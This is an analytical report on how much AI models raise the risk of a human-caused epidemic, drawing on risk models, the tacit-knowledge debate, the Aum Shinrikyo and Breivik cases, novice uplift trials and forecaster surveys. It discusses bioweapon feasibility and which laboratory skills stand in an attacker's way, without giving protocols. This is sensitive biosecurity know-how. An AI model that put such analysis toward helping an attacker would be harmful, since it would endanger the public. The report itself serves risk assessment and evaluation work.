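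A laboratory result alone may not be enough to cross the $100 billion threshold. When Righetti raises laboratory success among STEM graduates to 10% and changes nothing else, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year, and the increase is valued at less than $70 billion. To cross the threshold, he also has to assume that AI helps PhDs and people without a STEM degree, and that more people try. A developer could run further trials to measure how much AI helps these other groups, but could not find out by testing a model how many more people would decide to attack.

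### Where the two cases part

An explicit model helps to show where people disagree, although Righetti points out that researchers have reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism with similar models. In his estimates for STEM graduates, the 90% range for the number of people with enough money is fourfold, from 10 million to 40 million. The range for the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic is also fourfold, and the range for overcoming the practical obstacles is sevenfold. The ranges are much wider for the chance of laboratory success (0.1% to 4%, or 40-fold) and for the number of attempts a year per million capable people (0.003 to 0.3, or a hundredfold).

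The death toll is as uncertain as the number of attempts, but it affects the severity of an epidemic, not its probability. The low and higher estimates of probability therefore differ mainly over how much laboratory skill an attacker needs that AI can't supply, and how many people would attempt an attack if they had that skill. Trials with novices can narrow the first disagreement. Righetti expects the second to be harder to narrow, though he thinks government agencies with access to private information may be able to make more progress.

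## Whether AI can replace hands-on laboratory skill

People who give low estimates often argue that AI can supply instructions but not *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that is hard to write down. A bread recipe, for example, may say to knead the dough until it is smooth and elastic, but a beginner doesn't know how that feels, and reading more recipes won't help much. If growing a virus is like that, a better chatbot adds little to the risk. The laboratory evidence so far only partly supports this argument. Some novices in a 2025 trial had a workable plan and still failed in the laboratory. More of them went wrong while planning, and the AI systems they consulted often gave bad advice, which developers can improve.

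*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, traces the idea of tacit knowledge partly to the economist Friedrich von Hayek, who in 1945 described how buyers and sellers act on local knowledge that they can't fully put into words. Michael Polanyi later argued that science also depends on such knowledge, which researchers pass on through tradition and practice.

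### Why skill might stop an attacker

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions have never been the hard part of making a biological weapon, because scientists have published most of the relevant techniques over several decades. Biologists learn by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly under supervision, much as plumbers and surgeons do. Even moving a small amount of liquid accurately takes practice, and some students need more than 50 attempts. Someone working alone in a garage might take weeks to find out why an experiment failed, or might never find out.

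Governments have also struggled to make bioweapons. Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview with a scholar of weapons programmes, discusses the role of tacit knowledge in failures by well-resourced states. A state can hire specialists and doesn't have to hide from its own police, so a lone beginner would presumably find the work even harder. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. If everyone else mainly lacks practice, better instructions would not enlarge that group by much.

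Some people with laboratory experience think this exaggerates the difficulty. A reader who reports having worked with DNA replied to Olvera that most of the material is quite robust and that handling it takes only basic coordination and first-year chemistry. Both could be right about different steps, but an attacker has to complete all of them, so a few delicate steps could still stop most people.

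### Aum Shinrikyo

The main historical case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It then turned to sarin, a nerve agent, and killed 20 people in two attacks. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls its biological programme the most extensive known outside a government. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

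The cult's attempts to make biological weapons almost all failed. It produced an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin. One member fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of poisoning. The cult later tried to produce anthrax. Members sprayed both from trucks, but nobody seems to have fallen ill.

Much of what is known about these failures comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which drew on interviews with former insiders. When the first edition came out, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, blamed the cult's lack of practical experience. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." He thought a trained person could make chemical weapons by following the recipe. The cult's biologist was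 trained, but he had studied viruses, and the cult was trying to grow bacteria.

Aum's failure is good evidence that money and a scientific education were not enough in the 1990s, but weaker evidence that the cult failed for lack of hands-on skill. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the interview research, thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. If so, even an expert could not have made a weapon from what it had. The cult also kept producing material despite plain signs that it was harmless, which looks more like bad judgement than poor laboratory skill. Its leaders exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder, and they shut the programmes down several times because they feared police raids.

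A competent adviser, which today could be an AI system, might have caught some of these mistakes. But Bleek also thinks that if the cult had overcome the first obstacle, several others would have stopped it, including contamination and poor methods of dispersal. He attributes the failure about equally to the cult's bungling and the difficulty of the work, and he warns against generalising from such an odd group. Forecasters therefore can't tell from this one case how far AI would remove these obstacles.

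### The case against relying on tacit knowledge

In a RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier to attackers. They point out that knowledge stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. They break a technical project down into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that an AI system can describe each one. On their view, the barrier consists of many separate things that no one has yet explained to the attacker.

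Their main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no formal scientific training and used the internet to learn a series of difficult chemical syntheses. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, his notes show that he adapted written instructions to his circumstances and repeatedly worked out what had gone wrong. People who stress tacit knowledge say beginners lack these abilities.

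Brent and McKelvey also questioned three AI models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. In the first version of the paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), they called it a mistake to assume that developing biological weapons requires tacit knowledge at all. They criticized existing tests for overlooking how much AI can help people who are already skilled.

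These conversations with AI models show at most that a model can write down the steps. The dispute is about whether a beginner could carry them out, and text can't settle that. Breivik is stronger evidence because he actually did the work.

### Whether the chemical case carries over

Brent and McKelvey maintain that Breivik's chemistry was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations needed for work with animal viruses. Even if they are right, complexity is a poor measure of tacit knowledge, because a five-step procedure can include a step that takes months to learn, while anyone might be able to follow a hundred-step procedure from written instructions. Applying Breivik's success to biology would require evidence that the biological steps are as easy to put into words as the chemical ones.

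Biology may require more hands-on skill than chemistry. Olvera notes that a trace of contamination usually makes little difference in chemistry, whereas in biology a single stray bacterium can multiply until it overwhelms the organism being grown. A beginner's small lapse can therefore ruin the whole experiment. Aum, with the same leaders and the same money, succeeded with a chemical weapon but failed with biological ones. The comparison is rough, because the equipment and materials for the chemical work were easy to buy and the cult's biologist was working outside his field. Danzig's remark about a "hands-on feel" also concerned bacteria, while Brent and McKelvey write mainly about viruses.

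Breivik advocated biological weapons in his manifesto. Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that Breivik obtained any or could have made them. Nobody knows whether he seriously tried, so this lack of evidence is a poor guide to how he would have fared.

The case also has a selection problem, because Breivik is well known for having succeeded, and people who gave up after a few failed attempts leave no manifesto to study. A forecaster needs to know what share of beginners would succeed, and one success shows only that the share isn't zero. Low estimates already allow for some successes. Righetti's baseline implies that about 200,000 people with neither a STEM degree nor a doctorate in wet-lab biology have the money and ability to synthesise a virus. A forecaster could count Breivik among this small, unusually persistent minority without changing the estimate.

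### Which skills take long to learn

Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026), scientists at SecureBio, make a more moderate criticism in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices. But they think people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure that no one has seen before, which makes the easy skills seem as hard as the rare ones. They estimate how long each kind of skill takes to learn, based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

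| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

If these estimates are roughly right, the usual argument about AI needs some revision, because the most hands-on skills are the quickest to learn and diagnosis is the slowest. Diagnosis is largely a matter of reasoning, and AI has outscored virologists on troubleshooting questions. AI might therefore help most with the skill that takes people longest to acquire, provided the user can describe the problem well enough.

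Jia and colleagues point out that many people already have basic laboratory skills. US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year, some still at school, compete in iGEM, a biological engineering competition. However, most of these people learned in a teaching laboratory with working equipment and someone to ask, and an attacker would usually have neither. Jia and colleagues' argument also depends on their claim that the simplest route to causing harm needs only foundational skills. If it also requires troubleshooting that isn't documented, hands-on skill remains a barrier for anyone AI can't help with that troubleshooting.

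### Novices on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Scale AI and SecureBio, measured how much AI helps novices with tasks that require no hands-on skill. Participants took the VCT and seven other sets of biosecurity-relevant problems, all of which could be done on a computer. Ten people from non-technical backgrounds, such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with LLMs and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds worked on longer problems, usually one each, either with or without LLMs. Participants with LLMs could use several, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

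LLMs raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The gain was statistically significant, though most answers were still wrong.

Novices with LLMs beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On questions about human pathogens, novices with LLMs scored 41%, compared with 31% for experts and 10% for novices with only the internet. Experts scored higher on molecular biology, with 33% compared with 25% for novices with LLMs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use LLMs or consult colleagues.

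The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them, both on the VCT and on other tests. On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49%, while novices who could consult such models scored 25%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, on which assisted novices scored 28% and the best model 21%. A few participants found questions from that test posted in full online, which may have helped. On the other tests, novices seem to have rejected good answers from the models or failed to ask for them. Most tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred more tended to score higher.

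One result fits the view that information isn't the main obstacle. In a long task on designing a virology experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, and LLMs made no clear difference. Novices scored 53% with them and 58% without. The researchers suspect that having the paper removed most of the advantage of using an LLM. If so, AI may have helped on the other tasks partly by finding material that a determined person could find anyway. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and models sometimes refused to help, so this result is weak evidence.

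The study does not show that novices could do the physical work. On a computer, a novice whose involvement worsens the results can hand the whole task to the model, but in a laboratory someone has to understand the model's advice and act on it. This difference could make AI much less helpful in practice. Zhang and colleagues describe how their findings translate to a wet lab as an urgent question.

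### What went wrong in the laboratory trial

In 2025, Active Site tested whether LLMs help novices with hands-on laboratory work. It gave 153 novices tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus, and those with LLMs did not succeed significantly more often than those with only the internet. Many people took this as confirmation that tacit knowledge was the barrier. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reached a different view after reviewing the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND.

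They looked closely at one task that required participants to join pieces of DNA. Before any hands-on work, participants had to pick the right pieces from a supplied set and choose a suitable method for joining them. An LLM should have been most useful at this stage, because anyone with the right information can make these choices at a computer.

The original analysis suggested that participants had little trouble choosing the right materials. Of the 77 people with LLMs, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those requests included the right ones. Only 12 people then produced the correct result. On those numbers, about four in five of those who chose correctly then failed in the laboratory, which made lack of skill look like the main problem.

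But many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked which ones each person had used in their last attempt. The table divides the whole LLM group on that basis.

| Outcome for novices with LLMs | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
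| Had a workable plan but did not succeed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked regardless of their skill. Of the 29 people who reached the hands-on work with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. More than half still failed at the hands-on work, so the skill barrier was real, but it was much lower than it appeared from the original figures.

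The faulty plans were partly due to bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that LLMs frequently gave incorrect advice, especially when participants asked vague or poorly worded questions. Joe Torres, who helped run the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Beginners are likely to miss such errors because they are asking about things they don't know well.

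The 41% is probably too high an estimate for novices in general, because people who settled on a workable plan may also have been more careful or more able, and so more likely to succeed at the bench. The figures also cover only the LLM group and one task. Other tasks in the trial may require more manual skill.

### Why the cause of failure matters for forecasts

If novices failed because of bad advice, the trial's result could go out of date quickly. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that 2025 models made, and cope better with poor questions. The result would stay useful for longer if novices failed because they lacked manual skill, since a better model would then make much less difference.

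The DNA task gives a rough idea of how much good advice could help. If a better model had given a workable plan to all 60 people who requested materials, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. Doubling the success rate on one task is a substantial gain, and better advice might help with other tasks too.

Even so, better planning alone would not bring about the scenarios that worried forecasters most. The 1.3% estimate from Parry and colleagues' respondents assumed that half of the novices in a future trial would complete all the main tasks. Perfect plans would have raised success on just one of these, the DNA task, to at most about 41%. For half of them to complete every main task, novices would also have to do better at the bench. They might do so with more than the trial's eight weeks of practice, or with an AI system that could watch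 them work and correct them. The 41% is a limit on what better plans could have done in 2025, and a better model might raise it by helping people notice common failures as they happen.

Current models still make serious mistakes on harder work. Hindustan Times reports that PhD-level experts using Anthropic's Mythos and Opus models wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments, and wrote them faster, than experts with only the internet. Yet every protocol contained critical errors that would have made the experiment fail. An expert might catch such errors at the bench, but a novice probably would not. The need for tacit knowledge is little protection against trained biologists, who already have that knowledge and account for most of the risk in Righetti's baseline. Even a forecaster who is sure that novices will keep failing still has to estimate how much AI helps people who already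 have the manual skills.

Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts Olvera interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to make expertise easier to transfer one day. For now, automated laboratories are built for particular projects, and experts have to recalibrate them for each new procedure. A forecast for 2028 can reasonably give automation less weight than better advice, which novices can already get from newer models. Repeating the trial with those models would help separate the two explanations. If many more novices formed workable plans but the share of them who succeeded stayed near 41%, hands-on skill would be the main remaining obstacle on that task.

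## What a laboratory trial with novices did to the forecasts

Forecasts about an epidemic in 2028 can't be scored yet, but researchers could use Active Site's 2025 trial to check a related prediction. Before they knew the outcome, 77 forecasters estimated how many novices would complete the trial's three core laboratory tasks. The median forecast was 27% for novices with LLMs. Only 5.2% of them succeeded, slightly fewer than in the group that had only the internet. Although the forecasters had badly overestimated how much AI would help a beginner in 2025, their median estimate of the risk for 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

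### How the trial worked

Hong, Kleinman, Mathiowetz and colleagues report the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 paid participants who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so the "novices" were new to laboratory work but not necessarily to biology.

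The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the result can't be due to those filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before the assignment. They then worked in a fully equipped laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. They knew the goal of each task but received no instructions and had to work out which materials to use. They were not allowed to get help from other people or study at home.

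The core tasks were growing human cells (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus that can't reproduce on its own. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, scientists usually consider this virus easier to make than influenza. The trial also included a warm-up task in pipetting (measuring out tiny volumes of liquid) and an extra task in measuring RNA. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

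An attacker's work would be harder than the participants' in several ways. Participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project, obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues had simplified some tasks, especially the cloning. But a determined attacker might work for longer than eight weeks and would be free to study in the evenings.

### The results

Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet. The difference was far from statistically significant. Hong and colleagues had registered this comparison in advance as the trial's main measure.

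| Task | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement (extra) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in cell culture. If LLMs made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the LLM group's favour about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. When Hong and colleagues excluded the 25 people who had quit or missed too many sessions, the success rates in cell culture were 80% with LLMs and 63% without, a difference that met the threshold. That comparison is less reliable because people may have quit or stayed partly because of how well their work was going. The researchers also tested several tasks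 without lowering the threshold to account for the number of tests, so one borderline result is not very surprising.

People with LLMs also tended to get further in tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the LLM group. This is weaker evidence than 21 of 22 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries forward. In a statistical model of this progress, the probability that LLMs helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

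Success was concentrated in a few people. Only participants who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. If success at virus production had been unrelated to success at cloning, about four people across both groups would have completed all three core tasks, but nine did. This fits the objection from Righetti's reviewers that people who succeed at one step are more likely to succeed at the next.

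### What nine successes can rule out

There were only nine successes in total, so chance matters a great deal, and two more in the LLM group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size by assuming that about 19% would succeed with the internet and 40% with LLMs. The internet group's success rate was much lower than that, and they calculate that at this rate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

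If LLMs doubled a novice's chance of completing the core tasks, from 4% to 8%, the trial would produce on average about three successes in the internet group and six in the LLM group. The internet group would still have more successes roughly one time in ten, by chance. The trial therefore can't rule out a doubling, which would be a large effect if many people might misuse the skill.

The trial gives much firmer evidence about how many novices succeed. A 95% confidence interval for the LLM group's success rate runs from about 2% to 13%, well below the median forecast of 27%. If the true rate had been 27%, about 21 people would have been expected to succeed, and the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. Righetti, a senior author of both the trial and the risk model, later wrote for METR (2026), an AI safety group, that novices' ability had previously been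 a major point of disagreement. His model assumes that 1% of STEM graduates could synthesise a virus in a laboratory without AI. The internet group's 6.6% success rate doesn't contradict that figure, because the trial's tasks were easier and the participants had everything they needed.

Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model treats the effects of LLMs on different tasks as related, so the many successes in the easier tasks help to estimate the effect on the harder ones. They estimated that a novice with LLMs is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as a novice without them. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model is right. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate is 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35), even though the LLM group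 did slightly worse in the trial.

The 1.32 estimate is more trustworthy if LLMs that help people grow cells are also likely to help them with cloning. The participants' conversations with the LLMs give some reason to doubt this, because people got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled to get correct answers about cloning. Hong and colleagues also didn't plan this analysis in advance, so it is more useful as a suggestion for the next trial than as a finding. With or without the statistical model, the data make a fivefold effect on the core tasks look very unlikely. The simple comparison of four successes with five gives a ratio of 0.79, and the upper limit of its confidence interval is also 2.62.

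### What the forecasters had predicted

Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks. The table gives the median answers.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
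| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated how well novices would do even without AI. Based on the median forecasts, virologists expected LLMs to raise the success rate by about a third, while superforecasters expected them to double it. In percentage points, the two groups expected nearly the same gain, ten for virologists and eight for superforecasters.

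The statistical evidence that the groups really differed is weak. Parry and colleagues compared virologists with everyone else and found p-values (the probability of a difference at least that large by chance) of 0.065 for the prediction with LLMs and 0.179 for the one without. When they compared superforecasters with the two expert groups combined, the p-values were 0.239 and 0.727. None of the four is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But these tests compare averages, so a few extreme answers can hide a real difference between typical members of two groups.

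Parry and colleagues also drew many random samples from their respondents to see how often the order of the groups changed. In more than 75% of the samples, superforecasters still had the lowest medians and virologists the highest. Parry and colleagues call the order robust, which seems generous, since it may have changed in nearly a quarter of the samples.

Other people close to the trial made the same mistake. The researchers who designed it had assumed a 40% success rate with LLMs, which matched the virologists' median forecast. Participants without access to LLMs became more convinced between the second and eighth weeks that LLMs would have helped them, while those with access became less convinced that LLMs were helping. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

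### How the risk estimates moved

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the trial's results and asked again about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. Of the 65 who answered, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate for the 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had best predicted the trial's results, six lowered their estimate, eight kept it the same and one raised it, and the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

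Individual forecasts can change more than the group's median does. If someone went from 5% to 1%, the median would not move, because that person would still be above it. The published medians for the two surveys therefore can't show how far a typical person who changed their mind moved.

The trial may not have caused all of the change, because respondents also saw each other's forecasts before they answered again. Someone who had said 5% and then learned that three-quarters of the others had said 1% or less had a reason to lower that estimate regardless of the trial's results. The spread of the estimates narrowed considerably, as one would expect if people were moving toward each other. Since respondents received both kinds of information, nobody can say how much each contributed.

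Parry and colleagues do not explain why nine people raised their estimates. Some may have expected almost every novice to fail, whereas about 23 of the 153 participants produced the virus, nine of them without AI. Righetti told Hindustan Times that the success of any novices should not be dismissed. Others may have been reacting to other people's forecasts or to AI models released since the first survey.

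### Why a large surprise changed so little

The forecasters took the result seriously as evidence about novices. Parry and colleagues report that the forecasters lowered their estimates of novices' ability to make a complete virus notably more than their estimates of the risk. A trial with novices gives little information about accidents, states or trained biologists.

In Righetti's model, people without a PhD in wet-lab biology account for only about a quarter of the baseline risk from small-group attacks. If the trial persuaded a forecaster who accepted this model to halve her estimate of these people's laboratory success, her estimate of the total risk would fall by only about an eighth, from 0.16% to 0.14%. By that standard, a fall from 0.3% to 0.2% is quite large.

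The forecast was also for 2028, and the trial tested models from mid-2025. Someone who expects rapid progress can accept that those models helped little and still think that models in 2028 will help more. Writing for METR, Righetti says the result suggests that the risk at the time was lower than most experts had thought from benchmark scores, but he also explains why such a trial might underestimate what AI can do outside it. People may need longer to learn how to use the models well, and other developers may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. He notes that 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, although images might help with troubleshooting. But more use may not have made a difference. Hong and colleagues found that neither heavier use of LLMs nor more uploaded images predicted success in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to analyze this way.

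Many forecasters may also have left their high expectations of the trial out of their risk estimates. Parry and colleagues asked them to estimate the risk given different results from a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices with LLMs completed the core tasks, and 0.7% if 25% did so while the internet group stayed at 5%. The median forecast for the 2025 trial was that 27% would succeed. Someone who expected that should have expected at least as many to succeed with better models a year later, so their overall risk estimate should have been near 0.7%, but the median overall estimate was 0.3%.

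This comparison is rough, because the median forecaster may be a different person on each question. The 25% scenario also assumed a bigger effect from AI than the median forecaster had expected, since it put the internet group at 5% rather than 12%. Still, if expecting novices to do well hadn't raised forecasters' estimates of the risk, they had little reason to lower those estimates much when novices did badly.

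### Forecasts for future trials

Respondents' median estimate of the annual risk was 1.3% if half of the novices with LLMs were to succeed in the imagined repeat of the trial. Across the three conditional estimates, the annual risk rises by roughly 0.2 percentage points for every additional 10 percentage points of novices who succeed. Most respondents also thought that success at the trial's tasks would correlate closely with the ability to make an influenza virus over several months.

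Parry and colleagues report that, after learning the 2025 result, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of novices with LLMs would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The middle half of the answers ran from 6% to 7.5% for 2026 and from 8% to 15% for 2030. The estimates of 0.7% and 1.3% therefore apply to success rates that most of these forecasters now considered unlikely before 2030, although the median forecaster had expected the lower of the two in 2025.

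The forecasts for 2026 are so close together that one repeat of the trial could hardly show which was most accurate. In a group of 77, the difference between 6% and 7.5% is about one person. If the true rate were 7%, chance alone could easily produce anywhere from two to ten successes.

The 7% figure may be too low. In 2025, 14 people with LLMs produced the virus, but only four of them completed all the core tasks. The other ten must have failed at cloning, since they couldn't have attempted virus production without succeeding at cell culture. Cloning is also the task on which the models often gave bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of those mistakes. If better advice had helped five of the ten succeed at cloning, nine people, or about 12%, would have completed the core tasks, which is slightly more than the median forecaster predicted for 2030.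 The forecasters answered before this analysis came out.

Based on the same numbers, better advice on cloning alone would probably not raise the success rate to 25%. Even if all ten had succeeded at cloning, only 18% of the LLM group would have completed the core tasks. More people would also have to succeed at producing the virus.

### Later laboratory evidence

No results from a wet-lab trial with 2026 models seem to have been published by early November 2026. In May, Hindustan Times reported that Active Site had scheduled a follow-up for later in the year. The AI company Reflection says in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that its own wet-lab trials are at an early stage.

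In a small planning test published by Reflection, 20 novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, each using only one AI model. Nine of the ten who used Reflection's Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten who used a rival model, Kimi K3. These novices had to plan a whole project in one afternoon without the internet, whereas Active Site's participants had eight weeks to work on separate tasks, so the low scores don't necessarily contradict the idea that newer models have removed the obstacle of bad plans. The test also had no group without AI, so it doesn't measure how much either model helped.

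Earlier wet-lab studies are too small to add much evidence. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2025. Anthropic's study had eight participants and found no evidence of a benefit from AI. In the other study, participants with AI tended to do better, but it had only five people in each group, far too few to distinguish a real effect from luck.

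There is so little evidence of this kind in large part because trials take so much time and staff. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that developers run on each new model. He also wants researchers to start developing trials with experts, which he expects to be much harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

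A trial with trained biologists could change the risk estimates more than another trial with novices. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, told Hindustan Times that people with advanced degrees in biology might be more likely to benefit from AI. In Righetti's model, doubling the laboratory success of wet-lab PhDs alone would raise the baseline risk by about three-quarters, while doubling everyone else's would raise it by about a quarter.

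## How many people would attempt an attack

Forecasters who agree about how many people AI would make capable of an attack can still disagree widely about the risk, because they disagree about how many of those people would want to cause mass death by disease. Past plots suggest that very few would, but there are so few relevant cases that estimates of the rate differ by factors of a hundred or more. The misuse cases that AI developers have disclosed do little to narrow that range. Laboratory accidents, which are part of the baseline risk, don't depend on how many people want to cause harm.

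### Why the share matters

An example with invented numbers shows how much the risk depends on motivation. Suppose 100,000 people could make and release a dangerous virus today, and AI raises that number to a million. Suppose also that one capable person in ten million tries in a given year, and that one attempt in ten causes an epidemic. The expected number of attempts then rises from 0.01 to 0.1 a year, and the annual risk of an epidemic rises from 0.1% to 1%. If only one capable person in 100 million tries, the risk rises from 0.01% to 0.1%.

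AI multiplies the annual risk by ten in both versions, but it adds 0.9 percentage points in one and 0.09 in the other. If the average epidemic killed a million people, that would mean 9,000 extra expected deaths a year in the first version and 900 in the second. Two forecasters could therefore agree completely about how AI affects attackers' skill and still disagree about whether it justifies expensive safeguards.

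AI has a smaller effect if the people it makes capable of an attack are less inclined to attempt one than those who already had the skill. Righetti assumes this in his model of small-group attacks. Several experts told him that biologists may be more likely to consider such an attack because they know it is possible, and more likely to try because they have a better chance of success.

### Why so few people would try

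In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports that biosecurity practitioners think attackers can't target a pathogen and have easier options, as did many forecasters in the 2022 tournament. The practitioners add that attackers can't control when a virus spreads, and that they would struggle to hide vaccinating their own side first. Olvera doesn't think AI has yet much changed how biological weapons compare with the alternatives, because it also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier.

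The behaviour of organised groups fits this argument. According to Righetti, al-Qaeda and ISIS had their scientists work on chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person. Most terrorists want to draw attention to a cause more than they want to kill as many people as possible, and people who act alone typically choose simple plots.

David Manheim remarked in Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and this applies well beyond biology. Many methods of terrorism need almost no training, so lack of skill can't be the main reason it is rare.

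These arguments apply best to groups with political aims, supporters and territory to protect. They apply less well to someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, because uncontrolled spread would be an advantage. A bomb also wouldn't be a good substitute for such a person, no matter how much easier AI made it to build one.

### Why a few might be enough

In a passage of *The Adolescence of Technology* that Axios quotes, Amodei describes most individual bad actors as disturbed and their behaviour as "unpredictable and irrational". He thinks attacks are unlikely to follow as soon as they become widely possible. But he thinks that "added up across millions of people and a few years", the risk of a major attack is serious, with casualties potentially in the millions.

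If ten million people were capable of an attack for three years, that would be 30 million person-years. To keep the chance of even one attempt below 10%, each person's chance of trying in a given year would have to average less than about 1 in 300 million. Nobody can measure a rate that low, so the claim that intent is rare enough to make an attempt unlikely, even with ten million capable people, rests on judgement.

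Righetti's examples of people who might attempt an attack are doomsday cults, some eco-terrorists and some anti-natalists, who believe that people should not have children. Experts said that the cult Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been available to them. Someone acting alone may also have fewer friends and allies they would want to spare from harm. Novelty could attract an attacker as well as deter one. Al-Qaeda at first doubted the plan for the September 11 attacks because of its scale and complexity, but later carried it out.

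Motives can also change quickly. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and that individuals with no connection to a group carried out half of them. Olvera thinks economic upheaval could increase the number of disgruntled people. She and Amodei say that pathogens able to target people by ancestry would create a new motive if they became feasible. But Covid-19 doesn't seem to have made al-Qaeda or ISIS more interested in biological weapons.

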